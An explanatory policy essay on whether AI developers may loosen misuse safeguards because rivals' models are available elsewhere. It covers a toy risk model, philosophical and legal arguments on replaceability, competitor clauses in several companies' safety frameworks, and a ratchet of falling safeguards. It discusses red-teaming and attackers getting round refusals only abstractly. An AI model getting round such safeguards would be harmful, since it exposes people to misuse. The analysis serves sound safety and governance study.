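The integral is just the average chance of success across everyone who tries. An assistant without safeguards raises *p*(*t*), because people get further in the same time. Safeguards lower it again by making people spend some of their time getting round refusals and replacing banned accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this lost time with a red team, a group of testers whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant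 at all. (One printed equation uses the unprotected assistant's curve for the world with no assistant, evidently by mistake.)

Their baseline contains no assistant, but an assessor can test an available-elsewhere argument by adding a curve for B that includes the time needed to find B and get it running. In this invented example, 100 people make an attempt, and defeating A's safeguards takes two months.

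| Time the person will spend | People | No assistant | A without safeguards | A with safeguards | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

If B didn't exist, A's safeguards would prevent 2 successes, reducing the number from 4.1 to 2.1. When B is available, people who can't use A freely do best by switching to B, and 3.1 of them succeed. The safeguards then prevent 1 success, half as many as they would without B.

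Most of what remains comes from the 60 people who will give the project only a month. They could have made progress with A, but they give up before they get B working. The ten most determined people hardly matter to the decision, because they do almost as well with B. Safeguards can therefore be useful even if they can't stop a determined attacker, contrary to the usual view.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. One assumption is that the assistant changes the risk only through its effect on time, which doesn't fit well for a person who lacks the skill to run B at all. Another is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which leaves out people who try only because A's product is at hand.

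Even so, the model helps identify which guess matters most. Suppose a hosting company lets anyone use B within minutes, so that the one-month group has a 0.9% chance of success with it. B's total rises from 3.1 to about 3.6, and A's safeguards now prevent only about half a success. The time a novice needs to get B working is therefore worth measuring, which a developer can do with a few volunteers and a harmless task.

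## Whether responsibility changes when someone else would do it anyway

Suppose a developer has done all this work and found that loosening a safeguard would lead to no more successful attacks or accidents. The rival's model is as good as its own, every misuser would switch to it, and nobody gains from using the two models together. Chief Judge Preston's objection in the Gloucester coal case, that one project's harm doesn't excuse another's, still needs an answer. Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse for decades, often using the example of a scientist offered a job at a weapons laboratory.

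### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) starts with a scientist who is about to work on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that a hired killer or a gas chamber supervisor at Belsen could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but Glover's own view, consequentialism, judges acts by their consequences, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the excuse.

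He first separates making no difference from making very little difference. Some differences look small only because the problem is huge. A donor who saves one person from a famine has saved a life, however many others are starving. Other differences are too small for anyone to notice. If one person runs an electric heater during a power shortage, everybody's blackout might last a hundredth of a second longer.

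Glover uses a story about bandits to argue that a harm too small to notice still counts. In a village, 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each has a plate of 100 beans. If 100 armed bandits take a plate each, every bandit has clearly harmed one villager. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, which across all 100 plates still amounts to one whole lunch.

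This is a good answer to a company that calls its share of a growing risk too small to matter, but it doesn't help when the share is zero. In Glover's example, one more vote for a candidate who is already certain to win has no effect on the election result. Similarly, a developer adds nothing to the risk if its misusers would all otherwise use an equally good model.

Many people would respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the answer depends on how one describes the act. Every developer dropping its safeguards sounds alarming, but much less so if each drops only those that prevent nothing. Insisting on the first description means ignoring what others will actually do, which can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then find that no others had.

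Glover has more sympathy for an argument from side effects. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can look for more useful work. His refusal may make such research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects are spirals, in which each act makes the next more likely, as when people sell a falling currency and frighten others into selling. A developer should expect similar effects. If it drops a filter it considers useless, it may find it harder to persuade legislators to require such filters, and its own staff may be quicker to approve the next exception.

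But Glover doesn't claim that side effects always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

Glover also considers fairness. If one of eight people pushing a car stops, the rest have to push harder. But he sees nothing unfair in one supporter of a winning party staying at home, because nobody else's vote takes more effort. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even when this burdens nobody. A developer that loosens its safeguards first is like the person who stops pushing, because it can take customers from rivals that keep theirs and so make their caution more expensive. A developer that loosens after everyone else is more like the voter who stays at home.

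### Williams on George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a similar scientist in *Against Utilitarianism*, an essay first published in 1973. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

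A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, will say that George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. Bernard Williams doubts that this is right, but he objects mainly to the utilitarian's reasoning, which gives the same weight to harm that George does and harm that he fails to prevent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* calls this position "negative responsibility". It leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". If George must drop his deepest convictions whenever another chemist's plans change which choice produces the most well-being, his actions no longer come from those convictions, which Williams calls a loss of integrity.

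He also thinks that side effects can't change the utilitarian answer for George. George's decision isn't public enough to set a precedent, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. That is plausible for an unknown chemist, but not for a leading AI developer. Its rivals study what it releases, and several have policies that allow them to respond. Glover's argument from side effects is therefore stronger for the developer than for George.

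Glover uses the name "Solzhenitsyn principle" for the idea that one must not personally take part in evil. It comes from the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this, but he distinguishes admiring them from agreeing with their decisions. If a refusal makes the outcome worse, other people are harmed so that the refuser can avoid taking part. Strong feelings are also an unreliable guide to what is wrong, since an atheist with a strict religious upbringing may still feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday.

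Unlike George, who would slow the weapons research by taking the job, a developer doesn't make its rival's model safer by loosening its own, so it needs to point to some other benefit, such as help for honest users. It is also unclear whether a company can have integrity in Bernard Williams's sense, because it hasn't built a life around its convictions, though its employees may have. An engineer whose manager tells her to remove a filter she believes in is in much the same position as George, and the company's estimate of displacement doesn't settle what she should do.

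### When two models are each enough

In George's case, only one person will do the work. The excuse is harder to assess when two developers both leave equally capable models unprotected, like companies A and B in the earlier example. An attack would have been stopped only if both companies had refused to do so. If we judge each company only by the difference it makes, neither has done any harm. Philosophers call the harm from such an attack *overdetermined*, meaning it had more causes than it needed.

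Derek Parfit (1984) gives a starker example in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*. X and Y both shoot him, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither changed whether he died. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and he blames the assumption that only the effects of each single act matter. On his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together do harm. X and Y are guilty because they kill him together. By the same reasoning, A can't use B's conduct as an excuse.

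But Parfit also shows why replaceability matters. In another example, rising floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people to work the lift that would save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. He should save the ten, because the other four can rescue the miners without him. If he joined them, he could claim a fifth of the credit for a hundred lives, or twenty, but no more miners would be saved and the ten people would die.

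Ben Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit is inconsistent about whether taking part in a joint effort counts morally. The two examples do seem to conflict, since Parfit gives the fifth rescuer no credit for belonging to the group that saves the miners but blames X for belonging to the pair that kills. Someone defending Parfit could say that taking part always counts for something but that other things can outweigh it. X loses nothing important by holding his fire, whereas the fifth rescuer gives up the chance to save ten other people by joining the group. This defence seems reasonable, but it also helps developers, because a large enough benefit to honest users could then outweigh the reason against taking part in a joint harm.

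Responsibility also depends on what the companies could still do together. If A and B are the only sources, they could stop the attack by both refusing. Parfit describes a conditional agreement for such problems, in which each party promises to do its share if the others make the same promise. Such an agreement is difficult for large groups but should be easier for two companies. A company that never proposed one has a poor excuse if it says it could do nothing alone. If an equally capable open-weight model is already on thousands of hard drives, refusing now would not protect the victim, even if both companies agreed to it. Everyone who released a model may still share the blame for the situation.

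### How courts handle several causes

Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. Meta's safety framework uses a similar test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The but-for test works well for most accidents, but it can excuse everyone when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a railway whose fire had merged with others could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

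In their policy brief on competitors, Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines during his career, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, so each owner can say that the man would have become ill anyway because of the other four. If one exposure isn't enough, a man who had worked at only two of the mines could sue both owners under the but-for test, because he would have stayed well without either. Under the same test, the man with five negligent employers would get nothing. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions avoid this result by holding every owner liable.

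In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the best-known English case about asbestos and causation, several employers had negligently exposed workers who later developed mesothelioma, and medical science couldn't show whose asbestos was responsible. This differs from a case where someone else would have caused the harm anyway, because one employer might well have been the but-for cause. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that a worker could succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have since kept this exception narrow.

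It is uncertain how these rules would apply to AI, and no court appears to have decided whether a developer can escape liability by showing that a rival's model would have given the same help. The developer could argue that the attacker's own decision to commit a crime was the real cause, an argument the mine owners didn't have. But the man in the example breathed dust at every mine, while an attacker may have used only A's model. In that case, the availability of B's model may not help A, because courts don't normally excuse a gunman on the grounds that a second one was ready to shoot.

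Williams and colleagues think liability could arise when several models contribute to harming the same person, for example by producing sexual images without consent. They call this a real risk in principle but don't attempt a full legal analysis. They also point out that a company may be in a particularly weak position if it adds a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor, since it can hardly claim it didn't foresee the harm. This might also make a company reluctant to add a safeguard it may later want to remove.

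### The price of clean hands

A developer that refuses regardless of what others do can harm people without preventing any attacks. Suppose that a filter blocks 10,000 legitimate requests a year from people who defend computer networks, and each blocked request adds an hour to their work, while every attacker uses an equally good open model. The defenders lose 10,000 hours a year, and the filter stops no attacks. If they would have spent some of that time stopping intrusions, the refusal also harms the victims of those intrusions. The developer can say that it took no part in any attack, but its refusal has still harmed the defenders and their customers. This is Glover's complaint about clean hands, and it seems decisive in a case like this one.

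Real cases are seldom so clear, and the person judging them often has a stake in the answer. Glover raises the worry that most people don't reason very subtly and tend to favour their own interests, so a general belief in "it makes no difference" could do great damage. He replies in part that a consequentialist can consistently act on such reasoning in private, advice that Pomona College sums up as keeping the idea secret. An AI developer can't keep it secret for long, because users soon notice when a model starts answering questions it used to refuse. A developer that relies on replaceability therefore has to assume that its rivals will hear the excuse and use it too, perhaps with weaker evidence.

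## How companies and regulators have written the argument into rules

AI developers have written this argument into their own rules. Most of the leading ones publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will use when a model has them. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The exact number is unclear because some of the wording is vague. Amazon, for example, refers only to "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models.

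A *competitor clause* is any passage in such a framework that makes a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made the comparison with other developers after accepting that a model has a dangerous capability, to decide whether they may protect it less because others protect theirs less. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model counts as dangerous at all. Outsiders can notice when a company drops a promised safeguard, but they may never hear about a model that the company placed below its threshold because similar ones already existed.

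### The clauses side by side

| Clause | What triggers it | Evidence the company needs | Limit on loosening | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | No standard given | None, though Anthropic expects its added risk to be "small" | The overall risk from AI, including its own |
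| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's | The change, and information to show that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (security only) | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | No standard given | None given | Nothing specified |
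| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | What it knows about rivals' models and safeguards | Some protections stay whatever rivals do | Its reasoning, in a public report with redactions |

As written, OpenAI's clause is the most demanding. But both it and Anthropic's 2024 clause can apply before a rival releases its model. OpenAI's covers a model that a rival has developed but not released, and Anthropic's covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. People who want to misuse a model can't switch to one that hasn't been released, so for misuse it is false at that point to say that the model is available elsewhere, however reckless the rival may be.

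Only Anthropic and OpenAI explain why they want the option, and both give roughly the reason examined so far, that stricter safeguards would achieve little once a rival has gone without them. None of the six mentions the commercial cost of being stricter than competitors. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies are also considering this cost, but note that a reputation for safety can win customers and staff.

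### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. This was a defensive argument, since Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because its own AI could prevent harm, whether or not anyone else offered the same capability.

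Anthropic added a clause based on the available-elsewhere argument in October 2024. The clause required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and to make a case for regulation to the US government. Lobbying the government after the decision is a weaker check than consulting it beforehand.

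Anthropic did not give a number for "small". In the earlier example of developers A and B, dropping A's refusal raised the expected number of successes from 6.2 to 10 per 100 misusers. Someone applying the clause could not have told whether that increase was small.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this passage an "escape clause" and note that it was in a footnote. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.) The clause applied to everything the policy required, so all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Many people read them as unconditional, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

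### The rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had described the old one as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards. The new version drops that language and separates two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. The second consists of "industry-wide recommendations" that it believes all leading developers would need to follow to keep catastrophic risk low, but it writes that it can't commit to following them alone.

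For some dangers, the two sets are nearly the same. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, and it expects these to meet its own recommendation. The protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers, checks on users who get exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights.

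Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry differ more for models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons. Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-level protections to more kinds of request, but it recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights. That would probably take security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state.

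Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its new policy when announcing it. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial had left the question open, and more powerful models were out by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking rivals or governments to act. US politics had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, for example, had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

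The policy gives another reason. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the careless ones "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes beyond the claim that a safeguard prevents nothing, because a company could accept that a safeguard would prevent some misuse and still drop it on the grounds that the world would lose more if the company fell behind. It would then have to show that its presence among the leaders reduces risk by more than its weaker safeguards add. That is much harder to test than a displacement rate, and the conclusion also suits the company's commercial interests.

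According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. That lack of evidence used to be a reason to keep the strong safeguards, but now it leaves Anthropic with no duty to adopt them.

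### When rivals' conduct binds Anthropic

An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
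| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that each of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research.

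The word "all" also matters, because one careless competitor can release Anthropic from the stricter promise. Suppose that Anthropic and three competitors each have a highly capable model, and that two of the competitors can show that theirs are safe but the third can't. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so the appendix doesn't require it to delay. It only has to try to copy better safeguards from the two careful companies where the cost is similar.

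Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and says it will use its best judgement. In April 2026 it added that it may consider a pause even in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover. The promise to match better safeguards is also new, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it because it lets competition raise standards. It works like the available-elsewhere argument in reverse, since a company can hardly call a safeguard impractical once a rival is using it at a reasonable cost.

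### What Anthropic must show when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It released the first with the new policy in February 2026. Each report is supposed to estimate how much risk each kind of threat still poses after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it judges the absolute risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by such an analysis, the report must also cover four subjects:

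- what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing more powerful ones
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

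These rules are useful because they require Anthropic to put the argument in writing, where others can examine it. Readers can check any Risk Report for the four subjects. If they are missing, Anthropic is implying either that the industry-wide risk isn't high or that its decision didn't depend on its rivals, and readers can hold it to that.

The rules leave several gaps. The policy doesn't define a "major" role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and is also one of the two people who normally approve the report. Anthropic has to report what it knows about competitors, but it doesn't have to test their models or estimate how many misusers would switch. The board and the Trust can reject a weak argument, but relying on marginal risk doesn't by itself require an outside review. An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public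 version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for one at any time.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, thinks the old one distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have had to add very costly safeguards or even pause. He also argues that it is hard to choose good binding commitments years in advance. If there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down for safety, he writes, "the situation might be different", but he doesn't see that will today.

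His point about incentives is good, but it is also an objection to competitor clauses, because a company that may do less when its rivals are careless has a reason to judge them careless. Williams and Freund make a similar criticism of the old escape clause, which they say would have tempted Anthropic to call a marginal increase in risk small even when it wasn't. The same temptation remains whenever a Risk Report relies on marginal risk, though more people now have to see the argument and approve it.

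Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, came even closer to the available-elsewhere argument in defending the rewrite. He said it made no sense for Anthropic to stop when others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". This is stronger than the 2024 claim that the increase in risk would be "small". It would be true only if everyone using Anthropic's model would otherwise use another at least as capable, using the two together brought no added benefit, and accidents did not increase with the number of users.

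Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but later came to a mixed view. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that pausing would have been a far more credible warning than reporting that the risk is too high and going ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, and that it could also have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

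On balance, however, they prefer an honest statement of limits to promises Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they give it credit for the Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. In their view, whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

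The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, although he too thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. He argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound far more rigid than they were, and that this deserved criticism. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for stricter AI regulation, mocked the company for dropping its safety promises within two years of asking people to trust them.

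Mowshowitz also objects to the logic. He says the old clause was for emergencies, whereas Anthropic will now hold back only if every relevant rival does the same. He expects other companies' conduct to become an excuse for going ahead however great the risk. He answers the promise to match careful rivals with the remark that "reality does not grade on a curve". A model that is no worse than the others is still dangerous if every developer's model can cause a catastrophe.

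Mowshowitz goes further and says that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else, when the risk it adds would not be small. He is partly right. If Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, the appendix would require it to delay until it could argue that the risk was contained. But that promise doesn't cover a narrow lead, or a less capable model that could still help someone build a weapon. In those cases Anthropic would rely on its unconditional protections and its own judgement. Mowshowitz has promised to admit in public that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for a long time despite serious harm to its own interests.

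### OpenAI's conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework under the heading "Marginal risk". The first version, from 2023, had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

The clause concerns the safeguards that OpenAI requires for a dangerous capability. Once another developer has built or released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own if it meets five conditions:

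1. It rigorously confirms what the other developer has done.
2. It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
5. It shares information to support that claim.

The condition about staying more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and no other company in the survey has an equivalent. By itself, though, it requires little. In a hypothetical case, 100 people want to misuse OpenAI's model, and its safeguards stop 95 of them. A rival's equally capable model has safeguards that stop only 20 in every 100. Half of the people OpenAI's model refuses try the rival's. Anyone who gets help from either model has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds without help. Under these conditions, 43 people get help and about 4.3 succeed. If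 OpenAI weakens its safeguards until they stop only 25 people, 85 get help and 8.5 succeed. The number of successes nearly doubles, even though OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI would therefore have to rely on its other promise, not to raise the overall risk meaningfully. It gives no number for "meaningfully" and doesn't explain how it would measure the effect. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. The promise of public acknowledgement is probably the most valuable part of the clause, because outsiders could then ask for the tests and the displacement estimate behind the decision.

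In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document beside the Preparedness Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its chapter on assessing and reducing risk contains no competitor clause and doesn't list rivals' carelessness as a reason to accept more risk. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Rivals' products can still influence the risk estimate, because the company may use market analyses and lessons from other deployed models.

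OpenAI said at the time that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite of its safety rules, so the 2025 clause may no longer be in force.

### Google DeepMind's deleted sentence

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company added a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made all the protections conditional on the rest of the industry. The company removed the sentence in September 2025 but kept most of the reasoning behind it.

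The company still wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This claim is about how well safeguards work and doesn't explicitly permit the company to drop any. The claim is plausible for security, since a thief who wants a certain capability can steal the least protected model that has it. It is weaker for safeguards that protect a company's own users from bad advice, because those work whether or not other companies have them.

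The September version also keeps a narrower clause that lets Google DeepMind adjust the recommended security level if its model isn't meaningfully different in capability from "other publicly available models that have weaker security". This makes sense if those models have open weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a similarly capable one. But a closed model that the public can use through a website is also "publicly available", and a thief would still have to break into the rival company to get its weights. Poor security at that company therefore gives Google DeepMind a much weaker reason to relax its own.

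### Comparisons built into the threshold

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025. Meta's has the strictest test for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen "without this particular model". Taken literally, this test might exclude even a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%, because the attack could have succeeded without it. It might also exclude both of two equally capable models, since neither would be unique, which is the overdetermination problem again. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

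Microsoft treats the comparison as one part of a wider assessment. It considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", so the baseline changes as new tools and information become available. That baseline does at least include open-weight models, the alternatives that misusers can most reliably reach.

For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". The baseline changes slowly and the test is fairly demanding if those tools are search engines. But if they include every rival's latest model, Amazon could release a very dangerous model without reaching its own threshold, as long as somebody else had released one first.

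Specifying a date would remove this ambiguity. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It sets no such date for cyberattacks, where its lowest tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources".

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The wording from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from October 2025 or earlier. An assessor should therefore ask a company which version it is applying.

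### What the European Union allows

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a Code of Practice explaining how to meet those duties. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and tampering.

Williams and colleagues conclude that a company can apparently take open models into account when it decides how much security it needs under Commitment 6. The available-elsewhere argument is strongest here, because a person able to steal a model's weights and run them could almost certainly download and run an open model instead, with little extra effort. If the open model is at least as capable at every dangerous task, theft adds little to the risk of misuse. The company may still want to protect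 its trade secrets for its own commercial reasons.

It is less clear whether a company can use the same reasoning to weaken safety mitigations such as refusals and classifiers, which affect different people. Many chatbot users couldn't easily switch to an open model, and those who need protection from bad advice wouldn't try. A rule that makes sense for preventing theft could therefore expose many other people to harm if regulators extended it to these mitigations. The comparison in Commitment 6 is also with open models, so it doesn't support a company that points to a closed rival's poor security.

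The uncertainty is unlikely to come from a careless reading, since Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a company that loosens its refusals because of a competitor takes a legal risk in Europe. A competitor clause in the company's own framework doesn't exempt it from the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their frameworks.

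### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause, and Williams and colleagues describe no such case up to October 2025. Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards. In the July 2026 version of its policy, it writes that this "has not yet arisen", but it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. When Anthropic cited GPT-5.5 in June 2026, it was contesting a government order against Fable 5, and it later strengthened Fable 5's safeguards.

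The lack of announcements is better evidence about some companies than others. OpenAI has promised to announce it publicly if it lowers a safeguard because of a rival, so its silence suggests that it did not do so under the 2025 clause. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would have no such clause to invoke. If one of them decided that a new model added little to what was already available, the model would stay below the threshold, and the public might never learn that a comparison with competitors was the reason.

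## How repeated use can lower safeguards across the field

If a developer announced that it had lowered a safeguard because of a rival, other companies' competitor clauses might also apply, because another capable model would have weak safeguards. The result could be a *ratchet*, in which developers lower safeguards step by step and seldom restore them. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since each company can follow its own policy and each step can look reasonable to the people who take it.

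The examples below are illustrative. Most use an invented scale that rates models from 0 (no protection) to 10 (stops nearly all misuse).

### Matching the weakest rival

Five developers have equally capable models, each with a protection level of 8. One of them, E, drops to 3 to attract customers. The other four have a rule, like OpenAI's 2025 clause, that they may loosen their safeguards only if they stay above the weakest rival. All four drop to 3.5, half a point above E. Average protection across the five was 7 after E's change and is now 3.4.

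The safeguard floor (the weakest protection within misusers' reach) fell from 8 to 3 when E moved and stayed there when the others followed. A developer that stays above its weakest rival can't become the weakest itself, so a strict rule of this kind pulls everyone down towards the floor but can't lower the floor on its own.

Harm still rises, because some misusers would never have switched to model E, and honest users of the other four models lose protection against bad advice.

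Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. They expect other companies to follow quickly for fear of losing business, unless a government can intervene. A competitor clause makes it easier to follow, because it gives a company that already has a commercial reason to lower its safeguards a respectable one as well.

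### Misjudging the rival

The rule keeps the lowest level of safeguards from falling only if developers know what that level is. Suppose there are only two developers, A with safeguards at 8 and B with safeguards at 7. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 1 point and aims to stay 0.5 points above its estimate. They take turns reviewing their policies.

| Move | Who moves | Rival's real level | What the mover believes | Mover's new level |
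|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | B | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 8 | B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

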